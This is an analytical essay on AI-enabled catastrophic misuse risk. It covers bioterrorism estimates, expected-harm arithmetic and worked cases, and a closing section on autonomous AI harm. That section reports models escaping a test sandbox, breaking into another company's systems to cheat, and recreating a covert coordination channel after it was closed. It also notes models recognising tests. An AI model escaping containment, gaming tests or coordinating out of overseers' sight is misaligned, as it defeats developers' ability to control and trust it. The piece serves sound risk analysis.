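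It also explains why multiplying the chances of each stage can mislead, because some stages have alternative routes. If each of three independent routes has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A model that counted only one route would underestimate the attacker's capability.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, went further and quantified one narrow danger, that of a lone person or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. He assumed a future AI that enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also produced satisfactory attack plans. The trial of novices with mid-2025 models found no such increase, although it was too small to exclude one.

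| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Share of laboratory biologists with PhDs who would try in a year | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Share of other science graduates who would try in a year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

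In Righetti's model, AI affects willingness as well as ability, making science graduates twice as likely to try. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, probably because most of the newly capable belong to groups less inclined to try than the biologists. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records gave slightly lower estimates, with the annual chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

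All of these estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the annual chance with AI runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent, a factor of 85. The share of people who would try is especially hard to check, because at the rates he assumes, attempts would be so rare that decades of records could not confirm even a correct estimate.

### The charge of overweighting

The argument that developers give feasibility too much weight has three premises: developers test ability, they assume motive and organisation, and motive and organisation are what decide the outcome, judging by history. If all three are true, we learn little about the chance of a catastrophe when a model crosses a capability threshold.

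Developers mainly test ability, whether by questioning a model directly or by running exercises and uplift trials. Google DeepMind's biology threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds broader than ability, but the company still has to rely on tests of ability because nobody can observe that harm before it happens.

Developers only partly assume motive. Their tests show what could happen if somebody tried, which is a legitimate question as long as nobody treats the answer as a forecast. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* also offers some evidence on motive, citing a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons. Such states already employ trained scientists, so the assessment is poor evidence about the amateurs whom CB-1 is meant to cover. Developers say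 even less about organisation, which their exercises largely supply to the participants.

The historical premise is the weakest because it treats motive and organisation as if they had the same implications for risk. Motive decided what happened to many weapons that worked, such as the American biological arsenal and Europe's stocks of gas. But Aum Shinrikyo and Saddam Hussein's government had strong motives and failed for lack of skill and good management. Their failures suggest that a similar group could be very dangerous if something supplied the skill and management it lacked. The historical record therefore supports worrying less about capable actors who have held back and more about eager ones who failed.

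Threat models do weigh feasibility too much in one common use of capability tests. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold learns that a barrier may be lower, but it still has no estimate of how many people that barrier was stopping. That doesn't mean developers should test capabilities less.

### Why developers might still start with ability

Developers can measure and change a model's abilities within weeks, but they can't survey the world's potential murderers or remove their grievances. This is a good practical reason to start with ability, though it may lead developers to focus on what is easiest to measure rather than what matters most. They can also discourage some attempts by monitoring users, closing accounts and checking identities, which makes an attack riskier to plan. Their records of blocked requests could provide evidence on motive, although most people who ask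 an alarming question will never attempt an attack.

Open-weight models strengthen the case for testing models' abilities early. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can remove the safeguards and run the model in private. The developer cannot take the model back if it later learns of a dangerous user, so it has to consider everyone who might want to misuse the model for years to come. Today's evidence on motives is a poor guide to who those people will be. Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. If so, a closed model's safeguards may delay a dangerous ability by only about that long, and the delay is valuable mainly if governments and companies use it to improve their defences.

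A very large pool of users can also make attacks likely even if very few people would attempt one. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt mass murder with a particular weapon each year if they could make it. If only a thousand specialists could make it, there would be about one attempt every ten thousand years. If a hundred million people could, there would be about ten a year. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on a tiny fraction that nobody has measured. The calculation also applies only to people who can complete the whole task, who are far fewer than those who can question a chatbot.

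AI might supply the missing skill and organisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that most individual attackers are disturbed and unskilled, and that such people might gain the most from AI. Until now, the people most willing to kill at random have mostly been unable to run a complex project. A system that could plan the work, divide it into tasks and correct mistakes would help them do so, but they would still need a laboratory, materials and a way to hide the work from neighbours.

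Well-equipped actors are missing fewer of these things, so AI might bring them closer to a weapon than it brings amateurs, even if it helps amateurs more in percentage terms. CSIS cites research by David Allison and Stephen Herzog suggesting that AI could lower the barriers of technical and tacit knowledge for states that already have nuclear scientists and industry. That would matter most for governments that want the bomb and have struggled to organise the work, and much less for Japan, which has long had the means to build one but has chosen not to.

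Severe harm can also justify precautions when its probability is low. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the abilities those safeguards address. Waiting for a first catastrophe would provide better evidence, but the harm would be unacceptable. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year illustrates why a chance of about 1 per cent can deserve attention.

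But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution unless somebody also weighs the harm the precaution does. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including those from researchers working on treatments. A company can lift such a block once it has better evidence or more precise safeguards, so a low probability may be enough to justify it for a time. A permanent restriction would need a stronger case, because the harm to medicine would keep growing.

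### Two worked cases

The formula for expected harm per year, N × a × s × D, shows when better AI matters most. N is the number of actors who want the outcome, a is the share of them who try in a year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage if it does. The numbers below are invented.

In the first case, 20 groups want to kill on a mass scale, but nearly all prefer guns and bombs, so each has only a one in a thousand chance of trying an exotic weapon in a given year. In the second, 100 people want to use such a weapon, and one in a hundred tries each year. Each attempt must pass two easy stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, and a very hard one with a 0.1 per cent chance, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.001, or 0.064 per cent. A successful attack kills 10,000 people in both cases.

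| | N | a | s | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts are rare** | | | | |
| Before better AI | 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 4 |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 20 | 0.1% | 4% | 8 |
| **One stage is very hard** | | | | |
| Before better AI | 100 | 1% | 0.064% | 6.4 |
| AI makes both easy stages certain | 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| AI raises the hard stage to 10% instead | 100 | 1% | 6.4% | 640 |
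| The hard stage rises and twice as many try | 100 | 2% | 6.4% | 1,280 |

When attempts are rare, doubling their chance of success adds four expected deaths a year. The same 20 groups might also carry out 200 conventional attacks a year. If half succeeded and killed five people each, 500 people would die. If AI raised the success rate of those attacks from 50 to 55 per cent, 50 more would die. A developer worried about these groups would save more lives by preventing small improvements in conventional attacks than by preventing large improvements in rare ones, as Boko Haram's use of AI also suggests.

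When one stage is very hard, perfect help with the easy stages raises expected deaths only from 6.4 to 10. But help that raises the chance of success at the hard stage to 10 per cent multiplies expected deaths by a hundred, with N and a unchanged. An average test score could hide this difference, because a model that improves greatly at the easy stages may score higher than one that improves only at the hard stage.

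The first result also depends on why so few groups try the exotic weapon. If they simply prefer guns, the attempt rate will stay at one in a thousand, but if they avoid it because they expect to fail, better AI could change their minds. If the rate rose to one in twenty, expected deaths would be 400 a year instead of 8. A threat model that treats willingness as fixed would miss most of this increase, as would a test that measures only ability.

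### AI systems that act on their own

People can use AI to cause harm, but AI agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for, as the Medicare breach showed. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. An AI system's aims, meaning the outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about, come largely from training.

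Evidence about human motives is therefore a poor guide to how an AI system would behave. An AI system has no city to lose, no need for victims who can pay, and no body to injure. It would have reasons for restraint only if its training or instructions had supplied them.

Organisational barriers also look different for AI, because developers can run thousands of copies of a system, all with the same skills, without recruiting or paying anyone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that if attacks become fully autonomous, their number may depend more on AI capabilities than on the number of human attackers. Even a tiny rate of bad behaviour could then matter. For example, a hypothetical system that completes ten million tasks a day and attempts something harmful in one task per million would make ten harmful attempts a day.

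An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gives the concern some support. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an isolated environment when the models found a way out and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They took information that helped them cheat on the test. By one account, models accidentally given impossible tasks had already been using shared equipment weeks earlier to coordinate their cheating. OpenAI closed that channel, but the models recreated it within days and used it in the later break-in.

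The models' behaviour is consistent with trying to score well, an aim that training could easily have produced. No human attacker wanted Hugging Face's systems compromised, so a threat model built around human motives would not have covered this danger. A test of ability would at least have shown that the models could compromise those systems.

There are also good reasons for doubt. The models were cheating on a test, and nothing in the account suggests they were trying to cause mass harm. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks and had failed to act properly on earlier warnings, so better precautions might have prevented the break-in. The other known incidents with AI agents have done little damage. CSIS thinks it is hard to argue that rogue agents will soon be able to make biological weapons, because the work still requires materials, equipment and people in a laboratory.

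Developers' own assessments are fairly reassuring, though less so than before. Anthropic judged that there was a "very low" risk of its Opus 5 model acting against the company's intentions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the company has since raised its assessment of this kind of risk to "low". Anthropic was judging its own products, and its assessments cover present models rather than much more capable ones.

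Developers can study an AI system's willingness to cause harm more directly than a terrorist's, by placing the system in the same tempting situation thousands of times and counting how often it misbehaves. But some models now show signs of recognising tests, and a system that behaves well when tested may behave differently in real use. Google DeepMind responds by trying to train systems that do not pursue harmful aims, then limiting their access and monitoring them as if the training had failed. A developer can set such limits without knowing a system's aims, but has to know what the system can do to set them well.
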